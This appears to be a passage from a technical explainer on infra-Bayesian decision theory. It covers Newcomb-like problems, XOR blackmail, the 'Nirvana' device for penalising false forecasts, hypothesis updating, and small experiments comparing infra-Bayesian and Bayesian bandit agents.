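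If the predictor instead copies the player's last choice, taking one box guarantees nothing on any single day. The learner then has to choose plans that last several days, like the batches used to lower policy regret.

Kosoy's other example is XOR blackmail, a problem in which evidential decision theory seems to give bad advice. A house may have termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether it does and can predict the owner perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on receiving the letter. (XOR is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

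An owner who has received the letter knows that if she pays, there are no termites, and if she refuses, there are. Paying is much better news, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But her payment has no effect on the termites. If 1 per cent of houses have them, the two policies cost:

| Policy | When the letter arrives | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No termites (99% of rounds) | $10,000 + $990 = $10,990 |
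| Refuse | Termites (1% of rounds) | $10,000 |

Suppose the owner faces this every year and considers two hypotheses. Under the base-rate hypothesis, the house has termites in 1 per cent of years, whatever she does, so she can guarantee an average cost of no more than $10,000 a year by refusing. Under the payment hypothesis, the house never has termites in a year in which she pays. This is consistent with all her observations, but it leaves open how often a letter will arrive. It is possible under this hypothesis that no letter ever comes and the house always has termites, so she can guarantee only that she will lose no more than $1,000,000 a year.

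The base-rate hypothesis therefore sets the benchmark. An owner who always pays loses $990 more per round than necessary, so her regret keeps growing, and a successful learner must eventually refuse. The hypothesis has to describe the chance of termites at the start of a round, because once a letter has arrived, an owner who would refuse is certain to have them.

Demski asks in reply what would happen if the predictor had much less computing power than the agent. An agent that settles on two-boxing might be drawn to the hypothesis that one-boxing would pay more, and an agent that settles on one-boxing might be drawn to the opposite hypothesis. Kosoy answers that if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that the predictor fills the box after a long enough period of one-boxing. If the predictor ignores those choices and only analyses the source code, the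 agent will two-box. In a variant where the predictor simulates the agent and fails if the agent runs programs that need too much computation to simulate, the agent could learn that the predictor cooperates when the agent cooperates and runs only programs that need little computation.

Demski and Kosoy also disagree about agents that care little about the future. When the predictor copies the agent's last choice, taking one box gives up a reward of 1 today for a reward of 10 tomorrow. An agent that values tomorrow's rewards at less than a tenth of today's will therefore take both boxes. Demski thinks such an agent could still regret not being a predictable one-boxer, while Kosoy thinks it simply gets what it prefers.

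Kosoy concedes that her approach fails when the reward depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not occur. Garrabrant's random-bit example is one such case, and the standard one is counterfactual mugging. No observation reveals the dependence, so the agent can't learn it. An agent that could make commitments visible to the predictor could test them, but Demski worries that it would make foolish ones before it knew enough. Kosoy suggests that commitments should expire, and doubts that every capable agent needs to solve such problems.

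### Making false predictions too expensive

The 2020 work replaced these early ideas and added a way to represent an environment that depends on the agent's whole policy. Diffractor and Vanessa imagine an adversary called Murphy, who sees the agent's policy before picking the worst environment that the hypothesis allows. This causes trouble in Newcomb's problem if the hypothesis contains one environment with a full box and one with an empty box. Murphy always picks the environment with the empty box, so two-boxing guarantees 1 and one-boxing guarantees 0.

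The infra-Bayesian solution is to write a forecast of the agent's policy into each environment. If the agent acts against the forecast, it enters "Nirvana", a state with infinite reward. Murphy chooses the environment that minimises the agent's reward, and therefore avoids every environment in which the forecast would be wrong.

| Policy | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
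| One box, without Nirvana | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, without Nirvana | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| One box, with Nirvana | 10 | ∞ | 10 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

With Nirvana, one-boxing has the better worst case. The agent never reaches Nirvana, whose only purpose is to stop Murphy from choosing a false forecast.

*Belief functions and decision theory* proves that this works for a wide range of problems. The agent considers a set of environments that depend on its policy and picks the policy with the best worst case over that set. If the set contains only one environment, the agent follows updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have been best to adopt before making any observations. The theorem requires that changing what the policy does in the distant future has little effect now. A predictor who fills the box if he expects one-boxing in the next 100 rounds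 meets this condition, but one who requires one-boxing in all future rounds does not.

The device fails if a false forecast can prevent the agent from reaching the situation that would disprove it. Suppose there are two transparent boxes. The second always holds $1. A perfect predictor puts $100 in the first if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on finding it full. The agent plans to take only the first box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Murphy can choose the environment where the forecast is that the agent always takes both. The first box is then empty, so the agent takes both, as forecast. The forecast is wrong about what the agent would have done had the first box been full, but the agent never sees it full and so never reaches Nirvana. It gets $1, no more than if it had planned to always take both boxes.

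A condition called pseudocausality excludes such problems. Suppose a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, and every history in it is compatible with another policy. Pseudocausality requires the distribution to be possible under the other policy too, so two policies that differ only in situations that never arise must allow the same outcomes. Here, "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible for an agent that always takes both boxes. It is also compatible with the policy of taking one box if it is full and both if it is empty, but a perfect predictor would never let it happen to an agent with that policy.

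This problem goes away if the predictor has a small chance of being wrong. The agent will then sometimes find a full box despite the false forecast, and even a tiny chance of infinite reward deters Murphy. For perfect predictors, *Belief functions and decision theory* adds outcomes that have zero probability but still count as possible. The ordinary Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail, counterfactual mugging and Death in Damascus are all pseudocausal and don't need these fixes.

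Infinite reward is mathematically awkward, so Diffractor and Vanessa also consider a Nirvana that gives the normal maximum reward of 1 in every later round. This version is closer to learning theory, but it may not deter a false forecast about something very unlikely or far in the future.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* instead lets the probabilities of an environment's outcomes add up to less than 1. The missing probability counts as zero loss, the best possible result for the agent, so Murphy again faces a penalty for false forecasts. In a repeated pseudocausal problem, whenever an agent following the best policy does worse in a round than it should, the remaining probability is multiplied by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.9, only about half a per cent remains after 50 such rounds. Murphy therefore can't keep the agent's average result below what the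 policy should earn.

*Belief functions and decision theory* calls its analysis of these problems "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the right hypothesis from the start. It defines regret under such a hypothesis as the highest worst-case value any policy can achieve, minus the worst-case value of the agent's policy. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some agent's regret under every hypothesis in the class goes to zero as the weight it gives the future approaches the weight it gives the present. The paper does not show which Newcomb-like problems are learnable in this sense.

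### Updating a set of hypotheses

An agent that plans for the worst case can easily contradict its own plan after making an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

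Before the toss, the best deterministic policy is to always say "tails", which earns 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only its future reward, each answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent sees no reason to keep to its plan.

The solution is to remember the reward each environment would have given if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the probability of one half, that reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

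| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now prefers "tails", as it did before the toss. In general, an infra-Bayesian agent stores each possibility as a pair (m, b), where m assigns weights to histories and b is a fixed amount of reward. If L is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the reward of a history, the update is

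(m, b) → (m·L, b + m((1 − L)·g)).

The first part of each pair keeps only the histories that are still possible. The second part adds the expected reward from the histories ruled out by the observation. The agent then rescales all the pairs together. When there is only one pair, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies. In this example, saying "tails" after heads with probability 3/4 would guarantee 0.625, but only if Murphy could not foresee the draw. An agent can still randomise by querying a random number generator, but they treat the generator as part of the environment, so they do not have to assume it is fair or secret.

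### Experiments with a small implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal and colleagues describe the first working program of this kind, for simple problems without changing states. They first checked that the program behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner when it has a single pair (m, b). They then ran the Newcomb experiment mentioned earlier, with a prize of 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. If α is the predictor's accuracy, one-boxing is the better policy when 10·(2α − 1) > 1, which means when α is above 0.55. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. At 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2. The agent took one box above the threshold and both boxes below it.

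This shows that the program can plan, but not that it can learn. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that this left nothing to learn. Since the hypothesis contained no unknowns, considering the worst case did not affect the program's choices. Any program that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same formula would have made the same choices.

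In their trap bandit, the agent does learn. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays more but not to whether the world is risky, so it prepares for the worse case. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

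| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull then adds 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 to regret on average, so in a risky world the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled that arm once, and the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In a safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, adding 0.4 to regret each time.

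The advantage therefore comes entirely from the wrong prior, since a Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well. The prior also had to be wrong by a lot. If r is the probability of a risky world, the better-paying arm has the higher expected reward only when 0.4·(1 − r) > 9.6·r, or r < 4 per cent. A Bayesian agent that initially assigned a 10 per cent probability to a risky world would also have been cautious at first.

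### Pessimism, cost and the choice of hypotheses

The most common complaint about maximin reasoning is that it is too pessimistic. A commenter on *Is infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning* says that when they don't understand some influence on their results, they expect a mixture of good and bad luck, not the worst possible outcome every time. Another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments shows how assuming the worst can make an agent miss out on reward. Arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and either probability may change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, even if arm 1 keeps paying more.

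Aryal and colleagues defend this, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payout as soon as the agent switched. But the agent also refuses to learn partly because it has only one hypothesis. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* describes hypotheses as possible laws that restrict Murphy, and the agent's task as finding out which laws hold. If the agent also considered the law "arm 1 pays at least 0.6", it would have to try arm 1 to have low regret under that law. It would then be pessimistic only about what the true laws in its hypothesis class leave open.

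Aryal and colleagues also concede that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. In the experiment with the two intervals, the agent chooses arm 2 and can lose 0.3 per round, if the average reward is 0.7 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can lose 0.5 per round, although one with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The experiments measure regret against the best policy for the true environment, so the linear growth does not contradict the √T bounds. The agent's average reward is always at least 0.4, so its regret against the maximin value is zero.

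Computation is a more serious obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve √T regret for robust Markov decision processes. Their market needs little data to handle a million hypotheses, but it still has to keep a bettor for each one. The program by Aryal and colleagues is fast, but it can handle only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems whose state doesn't change.

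The guarantee also depends on the hypotheses. A vague hypothesis is likely to be true but guarantees little, and adding detail strengthens the guarantee but probably makes the hypothesis false. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", although the theory may be a step towards better ones. It adds that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of irreversible mistakes, such as pressing Demski's button.

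### Do the bounds cover a predictor that reads probabilities?

In Appel and Kosoy's definition, the environment responds to the history and to the action the learner has just taken, but it does not receive the learner's current probabilities. Their regret is the maximum over all allowed environments for a given learning algorithm. Because the algorithm's probabilities are a function of the history, for every algorithm there is an environment that calculates those probabilities and responds to them. The bounds cover this environment as long as its responses stay within the sets that the hypothesis allows.

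But the guarantee may be very weak. In the example of Oesterheld and colleagues, action 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and action 2 gives p/4 more, where p is the probability of action 1. Under a hypothesis that allows every value of p, the reward is between 1/4 and 3/4 for action 1 and between 1/4 and 1 for action 2. The maximin value is 1/4, the lowest reward any policy can get, so a learner that always takes action 2 has no regret.

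A more ambitious hypothesis is that action 1 gives a reward of at least 0.7. This is true only if p is at least 0.9 in every round. A learner that starts at p = 1/2 makes the hypothesis false in the first round, after which its regret under that hypothesis no longer matters.

The learner can do better if its actions are whole policies, which Appel and Kosoy's framework allows. It could choose a value of p and pass it to a random number generator, as in the work with deterministic policies. A hypothesis that gives the expected reward for each p then has a maximin value of 0.75, and low regret requires choosing p = 1 nearly every time.

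This works only if the predictor responds to the p that the learner has chosen. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses p at random, so a predictor that reads its probabilities before the draw causes the same problem as when Exp3 chose between policies. While the algorithm is still randomising between values of p, choosing p = 1 yields less than 0.75. The hypothesis is then false again, and the bound guarantees nothing under it. Kosoy wrote in 2019 that an incomplete hypothesis could probably describe a predictor of probabilities, but that such a hypothesis would be complex and hard to learn.
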